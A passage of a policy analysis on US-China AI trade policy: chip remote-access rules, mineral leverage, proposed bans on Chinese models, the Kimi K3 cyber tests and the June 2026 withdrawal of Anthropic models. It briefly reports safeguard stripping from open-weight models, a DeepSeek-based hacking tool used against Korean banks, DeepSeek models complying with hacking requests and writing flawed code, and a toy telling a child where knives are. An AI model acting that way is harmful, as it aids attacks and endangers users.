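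Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

BIS said the rule's purpose was to protect national security and enforce existing controls. The rule's text also states an aim of making it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. Johnson connects the rule with growing worry about AI systems that help with hacking or the design of biological weapons. That would be a safety motive, but it is his interpretation, and BIS did not offer it.

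### Why November 2026 was the hardest test

This rule is evidence against the view that fear of losing minerals controls American chip policy. BIS issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi, and brought it into force on the day of their summit in Shenzhen. China's pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end on 27 November, eleven days after the announcement, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse.

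China protested at once. On 17 November, a foreign ministry spokesman called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they went against what the two sides had agreed (state news agency Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The same day, MOFCOM accused the United States of departing from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

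A week later MOFCOM extended the minerals pause for two months, to 27 January 2027. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility. Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a promise from the May summit. On 25 November the US government added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. As of that day, China had announced no countermeasure to the remote-access rule.

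Zhou also told The Straits Times that Beijing was waiting patiently for Washington to decide what it wanted and still had many options. Zhao Minghao, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, described a "re-escalation switch" that China could use if the next chip measure went further. The timing makes this somewhat more credible. Both of China's suspensions expire in January and the 90-day term for existing data centres expires in February, so Beijing will have to decide about minerals before it sees how strictly the Commerce Department treats the data centres that Chinese companies already use.

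The lesson of this case needs two qualifications. First, the rule came late. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called it long-awaited, and officials had been pressing Lutnick about Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025. Fear of escalation may have given Chinese companies about a year of access, a temporary but real effect on policy. Second, Beijing was unusually unwilling to retaliate, so the United States was defying a weaker threat than it had faced a year before. In the decision rule B > C + p × L, the loss from a cut-off, L, had probably not changed much, but the chance of retaliation, p, had fallen and the political benefit of acting, B, had risen.

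### Lobbying, summits and politics

Nvidia's lobbying is a good explanation for the H20 and H200 decisions, and perhaps for the long delay over Megaspeed. It does not explain why the government shelved limits on Chinese phone companies and electric buses, since Nvidia had nothing obvious to gain from shelving them. BIS issued the remote-access rule days after Huang resigned, which fits the lobbying explanation, but the rule stayed in force after Trump pressed Nvidia to bring Huang back and Huang returned by 25 November.

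Summit diplomacy accounts well for the timing of the 2025 freeze and the measures shelved in February 2026. It does not explain the major control that the administration announced in November 2026, as the president was leaving to meet Xi. Its influence is also hard to separate from that of mineral leverage. The United States obtained its pause on the rare-earth controls at a summit, so a government that wants to maintain its supply of magnets has a good reason to want summits to go well.

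Trump would have made some of these concessions even without a shortage. In 2018, five years before China began to license gallium exports, he lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, at Xi's personal request, complaining that too many people in China had lost their jobs. The Biden administration, by contrast, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a month after China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The difference between 2024 and 2025 may therefore come partly from who was president. But China's restrictions had also changed, since the 2024 ban covered a few minor metals, while the licensing rules of April 2025 covered magnets that carmakers could not do without.

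Domestic politics best explains the timing of the remote-access rule. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster said that scrutiny from Congress was expected. The Information wrote that the rule could help the department answer its critics. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as protection for America's lead in the AI race. In 2025 domestic politics had worked against tighter controls, because the dispute was hurting American manufacturers.

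China's political calendar helps explain why Beijing did not immediately retaliate for the November rule. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in 2027, where observers expect him to win a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. He was also due to meet Trump again at the G20 in December. The Straits Times reported that these were reasons for him to want calm. If they explain Beijing's restraint in November, that restraint is weak evidence of what it would do after the congress.

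Beijing had already shown during 2026 that it could answer American measures without restricting the general supply of minerals. In August it responded to new restrictions from the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security by tightening export controls on drone technology, opening a security investigation into imported office equipment and penalising several American organisations. MOFCOM described these steps as generally restrained (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)). So American agencies kept issuing restrictions during the truce, and China retaliated with measures less severe than restricting magnet exports.

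| American decision | Reason officials gave | Main rival explanation | Bearing on mineral constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts new curbs on chip design software, by July 2025 | Rare-earth supplies | Officials had imposed the curbs in order to trade them | Shows it, at low cost |
| Allows H20 sales again, July 2025 | Rare-earth and magnet talks | Nvidia's lobbying | Shows it, probably with Nvidia's help |
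| Avoids tough new controls, 2025 | None in public | Trump's wish to meet Xi | Fits it |
| Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Nov 2025 | Exchange for China's pause on rare-earth controls | Tariffs and farm purchases in the same deal | Shows it most clearly |
| Shelves technology measures, by Feb 2026 | None in public | The coming summit; delays that began before the truce | Fits it |
| Approves H200-class chips, by May 2026 | Case-by-case security review | Trump's support for chip sales | Fits it weakly |
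| Delays action on Megaspeed, until Nov 2026 | Avoiding a "blow up" with China, in Trump's account | Nvidia's influence; a criminal inquiry | Fits it |
| Issues the remote-access rule, Nov 2026 | National security | Midterm defeat and the Megaspeed affair | Counts against it, apart from the delay |

The clearest concessions all date from 2025, when China was withholding supplies or had just announced that it would. They concerned secondary measures, such as limits on a weakened chip, a six-week-old rule and even newer software curbs. The United States kept its ban on selling China the most advanced American AI chips throughout. Nothing in the public record suggests that China's negotiators came close to getting that ban lifted in exchange for minerals, and the American side excluded it from the London talks when its carmakers most needed magnets.

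## Restricting foreign AI models

Restrictions on foreign models limit what a country's own companies and citizens may use, whereas chip controls limit what a rival may buy. Many of the Chinese models in question are free and already stored on American computers. The three models that OpenRouter customers used most in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

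### What a government can restrict

A foreign AI model is easiest to block when it is offered as a hosted service. The model runs on the developer's own servers, so a government can order network operators to block those servers and forbid companies to pay for access. Some people will get around the block with software that hides their location, but few businesses would build a product that depends on such software.

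An app is slightly harder to restrict, because copies already on people's phones keep working after Apple and Google remove it from their stores. Most AI apps also have a website that does the same job, so a government that wants to stop people from using the AI has to block the service as well.

A government can ban its own use of foreign models without new power over private companies, because it is the customer, but finding the models is difficult. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

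Software built on a foreign model is even harder to restrict, because a buyer cannot easily tell which model it uses. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and says that approved American providers run the Chinese models it uses and keep the data separate. To enforce restrictions on such products, a government has to rely on what companies declare or inspect their systems one by one.

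A model's weights are a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. The copy then runs without contacting its developer, so there is no server to block or account to close. Its owner can rename it, or retrain it slightly so that a search for identical files will miss it. Users can also remove the safeguards and pass copies on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore treats the release of a dangerous open-weight model as irreversible.

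Governments still have one practical way to control open-weight models, which is to regulate the cloud companies that host them. The largest models need expensive hardware, so most businesses rent access to them from a cloud company. The US Commerce Department can prohibit foreign technology on security grounds under its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, argues that the Commerce Department could use this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or passing traffic to Chinese services.

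An order banning foreign AI models would change what law-abiding companies do, but it would not affect cloud companies in other countries or criminals with private servers. A ban is therefore much better at keeping hidden flaws out of business software than at preventing deliberate misuse, the danger safety researchers stress most.

### The listing that Commerce did not publish

In 2025 a US interagency committee approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department held back the listings, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (16 June 2026).

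Officials had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military. Under President Biden, the Pentagon had designated CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, a Chinese military company. At least 75 of the companies the committee had considered worked in advanced chipmaking, chipmaking equipment or AI modelling. Others had supplied parts for Russian drones that crashed in Poland. Officials had also flagged dozens of companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

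In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a note for CSIS, Koren and Spicher (2026) counted an addition to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After October 2025 there were none for at least eight months. At the earlier pace there would have been about seven.

Several people told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. None of them mentioned minerals. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay but said it used the list and other tools every day. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was "overshadowing" a national security tool.

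Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports, citing sources, that officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked four measures the administration considered in 2025. The measures were Entity List additions for several Chinese AI companies, a security advisory, an executive order making American firms liable for breaches caused by Chinese models, and supply-chain rules aimed at the models themselves.

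Both accounts are probably right about different measures. The executive order and the supply-chain rules would have burdened American companies that use Chinese models, so opponents of regulation had good reason to stop both measures. That motive does not explain why Commerce also withheld listings for a memory chipmaker and for suppliers of Russian drones. Fear of Beijing's reaction better explains those decisions and their timing, since the listings stopped in the month of the Busan truce.

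China's response to the Reuters report was mild. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated the usual objection to the Entity List, and Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay, if true, a positive signal for relations.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, is already on the Entity List but has gone on publishing models, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both offered them, according to Just Security. This suggests that listing the Chinese companies would not have cut off American access to their models, although one of Axios's sources said it would have done so for users without a licence.

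### Kimi K3 and the debate of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's abilities caused American technology shares to fall. On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model. BIS opened an investigation into Moonshot's access to chips, although an official told The Information that talks about adding it to the Entity List were preliminary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

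American business was divided. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179 start-ups wrote to the administration arguing that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence" and protect the largest companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. David Sacks, the former White House chief AI adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

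All of these people had something to gain. Nvidia sells the hardware that runs open models, whoever made them, and the start-ups wanted cheap software. OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained customers from a ban.

On 17 July, before the accusations, Xi Jinping warned against countries that stretch the idea of national security to put their own interests first, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). On 27 July, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) rejected the charge of copying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), and promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. It named no measure and did not mention minerals, but it did cite the American start-ups' letter. Beijing's best allies in the United States were the models' users, as carmakers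 short of magnets had been in the dispute over chips.

By mid-November, the threats made in July had not led to sanctions or to Moonshot's addition to the Entity List. Zhou (2026) confirms in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that no Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the list over the copying allegations by October. The 25 November listings concerned chip diversion, not models.

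In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a weaker step, requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters published this two days after BIS announced its remote-access rule, which Beijing promised to answer with countermeasures. So the administration was willing to anger Beijing over chips but was still trying to avoid doing so over models. Industry's objections may explain the difference, since the users of Chinese models are American voters and employers, while most companies that rent chips to China are abroad.

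### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

The public safety case against these models rests mainly on tests of hacking ability. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release.

In one test, AI models tried to turn 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into working attacks. Each attack had several stages, ending with running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model that had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking until then, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, whereas the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

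The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | not given as a single figure |
| Flaws taken to the final stage | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
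| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 | not given | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap than the number of complete attacks. The network also had no defenders and deliberately contained a route for the attacker. Still, the single success shows that a model anyone can now download can take over a small, badly defended network by itself once it has a way in.

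For the comparison, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions refuse many requests to carry out such attacks, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting them. A criminal may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

The gap has probably narrowed since July, when the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April that the company had judged too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in its joint investigation with the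 House Select Committee on China into American use of Chinese models. It adds that a user can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

The House report also describes breaches of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to press accounts it cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The tests raise concerns about this kind of harm. A South Korean ban on DeepSeek would hardly have stopped the attack, because the attacker was already breaking the law.

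A ban would do more to address faults that companies bring in unknowingly. CrowdStrike, a security firm, found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Running the model on an American server keeps the user's data away from China but does not remove these faults. An article in Just Security argues that governments should publish such tests first and base restrictions on the results, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. According to the article, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department withheld the results for months.

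### The cost of doing without Chinese models

Users choose Chinese models mainly for their price. The AI Security Institute compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These figures use advertised prices for models released between November 2025 and June 2026. A business might get a discount, but it is very unlikely to get the 98 per cent off Opus 4.5 needed to match V4-Pro.

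Chinese models are close enough in quality to American ones for ordinary work. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. American open-weight alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but the House committees found none that competed on both price and performance. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

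In the decision rule B > C + p × L, these costs belong to C, the direct cost of the restriction. With a limit on chip exports, the direct cost falls on a few chip companies, and the expected loss from retaliation, p × L, may be much larger. A government can therefore shelve a ban on foreign models because of its direct cost, even if it does not expect retaliation such as a cutoff of magnet supplies.

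The House committees make a different argument about dependence, comparing Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Licences are also becoming stricter. Any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3 commercially.

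Chinese AI models give Beijing less leverage than Chinese magnets do, because it cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. This also makes a ban on the models hard to enforce. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models tomorrow, American companies could keep running the copies they have, whereas a carmaker without magnets would have to stop production within weeks. Beijing could withhold new versions, and it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would hurt users gradually, over the months in which competitors' models improved, and they would have time to switch.

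### Bans on government use, and China's response

Most restrictions in force apply to governments' own computers. The American defence law for 2026 bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The law also bars the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions*. The No Adversarial AI Act would extend a ban to all federal agencies unless Congress and the White House budget office approved an exception, according to MeriTalk.

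The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced in the House on 1 October 2026, goes further. According to Zhou's newsletter, agencies would have to remove Chinese models from existing systems and could not buy software that relies on them. An American company that built a product on Qwen could no longer sell it to the government. The bill makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

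Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 applies only to the Pentagon but names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. It also covers "derivative models", meaning models made from a restricted one by retraining it, storing its parameters less precisely, merging it with another model, or training a new model on its output. Read literally, this would include Cursor's Composer 2. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a model trained on another's output contains none of the original parameters. Neither bill was law as of October.

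Other countries restricted DeepSeek earlier. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, after it claimed European law did not apply to it. Taiwan barred public agencies from using DeepSeek a few days later, citing information security, and Australia ordered it off government devices on 4 February. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app that month and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its practices. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from public administration in July. Only the Italian and South Korean measures affected the public, and neither concerned the model's dangerous abilities.

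China protested several of these bans as a misuse of national security, but it has not publicly linked any trade measure to them. It did retaliate when the United States acted against Chinese companies or their goods.

| Restriction | China's response |
|---|---|
| Foreign bans on DeepSeek, 2025 | Protests |
| Pentagon and intelligence bans on DeepSeek, in the 2026 defence law | No trade measure publicly tied to them |
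| Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, June 2026 | Bars sales of dual-use items to ten American companies |
| Threat of sanctions over Kimi K3, July 2026 | Promises "all measures necessary" |
| New restrictions by American communications and homeland security agencies, 2026 | Tightens controls on drone technology and penalises American organisations |

The difference makes commercial sense, since DeepSeek earns little from a free model on an Australian civil servant's laptop. No large Western country has tried to ban all commercial use, and the record is too short to show how China would respond. Chinese cloud companies would lose customers under such a ban, and MOFCOM warned against something similar in its July statement.

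### AI inside imported goods

A foreign model can also enter a country inside a product that buyers don't think of as AI, such as a car or a toy. A government can stop these products at the border, but that restricts trade in goods for which the importing country may depend on the exporter.

The American precedent is the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, issued in January 2025 under its ICTS powers. The rule covers the equipment that links passenger cars to outside networks and the software that drives them without a human. From model year 2027, carmakers may not sell cars in the United States if companies under Chinese or Russian control supplied the software for either system. From model year 2030, the ban extends to the hardware that links cars to networks. The department justified the rule on national security grounds, citing spying and remote sabotage, though automated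 driving is also one of the clearest cases of AI that can kill people.

The rule is enforceable because every car comes from a manufacturer that must declare its suppliers and has a lot to lose by not complying. It was also politically easy to adopt because Americans were buying hardly any Chinese cars. It exempts open-source software unless a company has changed it for its own use without sharing the changes. A similar exemption in a rule on AI models could let through many of the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials.

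When the US government restricted new foreign-made drone models and parts in December 2025, American police forces, farmers and power companies were already using drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The House committees cite this delay as a warning about AI models. Routers, which direct a household's internet traffic, present the same problem on a larger scale. The proposed ban on TP-Link routers was among the measures officials had paused by February 2026.

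Toys are the hardest case politically because the United States gets most of its imported toys from China. They also show that a product's origin is a poor guide to the model inside it. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, would discuss sexual subjects and tell a child where to find knives. The bear ran on an OpenAI model, so a ban on Chinese models would have missed it. A safety test for talking toys would have caught the problem regardless of where the toy or its model came from.

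Such a test would also give Beijing less reason to retaliate, because it would apply to every supplier. Factories could keep making the toys and use a different model, since most talking toys send the child's words to a model on a remote server. Regulators can block or inspect that service. As smaller models become good enough to run on a chip inside the toy, regulators would have to test the toy itself.

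### TikTok's algorithm in the trade talks

TikTok is the one case in which a foreign algorithm became an open item in trade negotiations. The app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, uses a model of each viewer's tastes to choose the next video. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The stated reasons were that China might gain access to Americans' data and influence what they watched.

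The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025, and the app went offline in the United States the next evening. It came back within a day, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law. He then postponed enforcement several times over the following year, although Congress had allowed only one short extension. Because the president could now decide whether the ban took effect, he could use it in bargaining.

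China could also block a sale of TikTok. In August 2020, when Trump first tried to force one, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to hand over the software. In March 2025, Trump said he might lower tariffs a little in return for a deal. A sale was close in early April, but after Trump announced new tariffs, ByteDance told the White House that Beijing would not approve it.

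American and Chinese negotiators reached a framework deal on TikTok in Madrid in September 2025, in the same round of talks that covered tariffs and export controls. China confirmed at the time of the Busan summit that it would resolve the matter. When the deal closed in January 2026, Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15 per cent each of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the new company, which retrains it on American users' data. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, had warned that a licence might leave TikTok with the reliance on ByteDance that the law was meant to prevent.

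The law on foreign control of TikTok's algorithm ended in a compromise that needed Beijing's consent. No one has shown that the United States gave up a chip control in exchange, and TikTok's 170 million American users gave Trump a reason to want a deal regardless of magnet supplies. China could withhold its consent only because ByteDance had kept the algorithm secret. Moonshot gave up the same control over Kimi K3 when it published the model's weights.

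## Countries that depend on both American computing and Chinese manufacturing

The United States and China can retaliate against each other's restrictions because each controls something the other needs. Most countries have little to withhold and depend on both. A Spanish carmaker may run its customer service on an American AI model and fit its motors with Chinese magnets, and the Spanish government controls neither supply. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the United States and China producer states and all other countries dependent states, with varying degrees of dependence.

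An AI rule in a dependent state can offend either supplier, so the decision rule B > C + p × L needs two terms for retaliation:

B > C + p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country wants to test every AI model sold to its hospitals, wherever the model comes from. The tests would cost $1 billion. The rule would also carry a 20 per cent chance of American tariffs costing $20 billion and a 5 per cent chance of a Chinese mineral cut-off costing $30 billion. Its expected cost would be 1 + 4 + 1.5 = $6.5 billion, so its benefits would have to be worth more than that. Banning only Chinese models would remove most of the risk of American tariffs but increase the risk of a Chinese cut-off.

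A small country also gains less from such a rule. The rule governs only the models sold there, so a dangerous model running elsewhere can still do harm across the border. A developer can leave a small market without losing much revenue, while the European Union, with about 450 million people, is harder to abandon.

### Where the computing power is

The United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power needed for leading AI models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS. The figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's total and China 15 per cent.

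For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources, and listed about 500 systems that had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when they began operating. They added up the advertised top speeds of each system's chips and totalled the results by country. The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the 90 per cent figure is reliable only if the missing systems have a similar distribution among countries, which the researchers think is broadly true.

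Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, calculated in October 2026 from customs records and domestic production data, that gives the two countries a smaller share. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves 18 per cent for the rest of the world, nearly twice the older figure. The two figures don't show a trend, because the older one counts large systems in operation and the newer one counts chips delivered. Smuggling also makes the Chinese share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of its computing power.

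Neither method measures who controls the machines. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A data centre one of them owns in Ireland counts towards Ireland's share, but the owner has to obey American export rules. Dependent states therefore control less than 18 per cent.

Building a national data centre changes the form of this dependence without ending it. CNAS counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries meant to make those countries more self-reliant in AI (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes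 from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most countries.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

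The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Press reports said an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

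Because AI safety rules often aim to prevent this kind of misuse, the order was closer to a safety rule than most chip controls are. However, the department justified it only on security grounds.

The letter made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and with no remedy under their contracts. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud companies lost access at the same time, because the licence requirement applied to the developer. Some had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task. Critics quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the order had taken the best models away from network defenders. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

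Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. American customers lost the models too, and Washington asked its allies for nothing in return, which supports his view. But a hospital in Lyon that relied on the models would still lose its software, even if no one meant to harm it.

Access returned in stages, starting with American institutions. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5, the more widely used model.

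The department lifted the controls at the end of the month. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, dates Fable 5's return to 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. Woodward and Rogoyski give 1 July for users abroad and say that it returned with tighter safeguards. The department had still not explained why it imposed the controls, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

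A government that restores access selectively can attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of a deal for American chips and a very large data-centre campus. Nothing in the record suggests that Washington used the June order to win a similar concession, but American officials now know how quickly the order took effect.

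### Was giving access to a model an export?

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce relied on two provisions. The 2018 export control law lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

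Neither was an obvious fit. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic problem. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a user who queries a model gets an answer, not the parameters or the source code, so it is doubtful that the company has released any technology. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

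The essay suggests that Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Letting someone query a model might then count as releasing it, because they could copy it through its answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of effort, and the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

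Legal opinion was divided. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended about a week later.

The November rule on remote computing avoids this problem because it requires licences for the chips in a data centre, not for a customer's access to them. According to Morrison Foerster, it also abolished the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model parameters. The United States therefore has no published standard that allied governments can use to judge which models might need a licence. If American officials become alarmed about another model, they may well send another confidential letter.

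### China's draft controls of October 2026

Chinese open-weight models seem to offer protection against another American order. A day after the June withdrawal, the Chinese developer Z.ai marketed its GLM-5.2 by promising borderless access, according to Lawfare. In October, Beijing proposed rules that could weaken this protection.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their list of export-controlled technologies. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban the export of 14 of them and require permission to export the other 26. The banned AI items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defence or core government work, and designs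 for chips with parts stacked in layers.

The restricted items matter more to foreign users than defence agents, which few of them would have expected to buy from China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through an online programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

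| | American letters, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two models from one company | 23 kinds of AI technology |
| Use over the internet | Licence for every foreign person | Not controlled |
| Running the model abroad | Licence | Licence or ban if it contains listed technology |
| Reason given | National security | National security and misuse |
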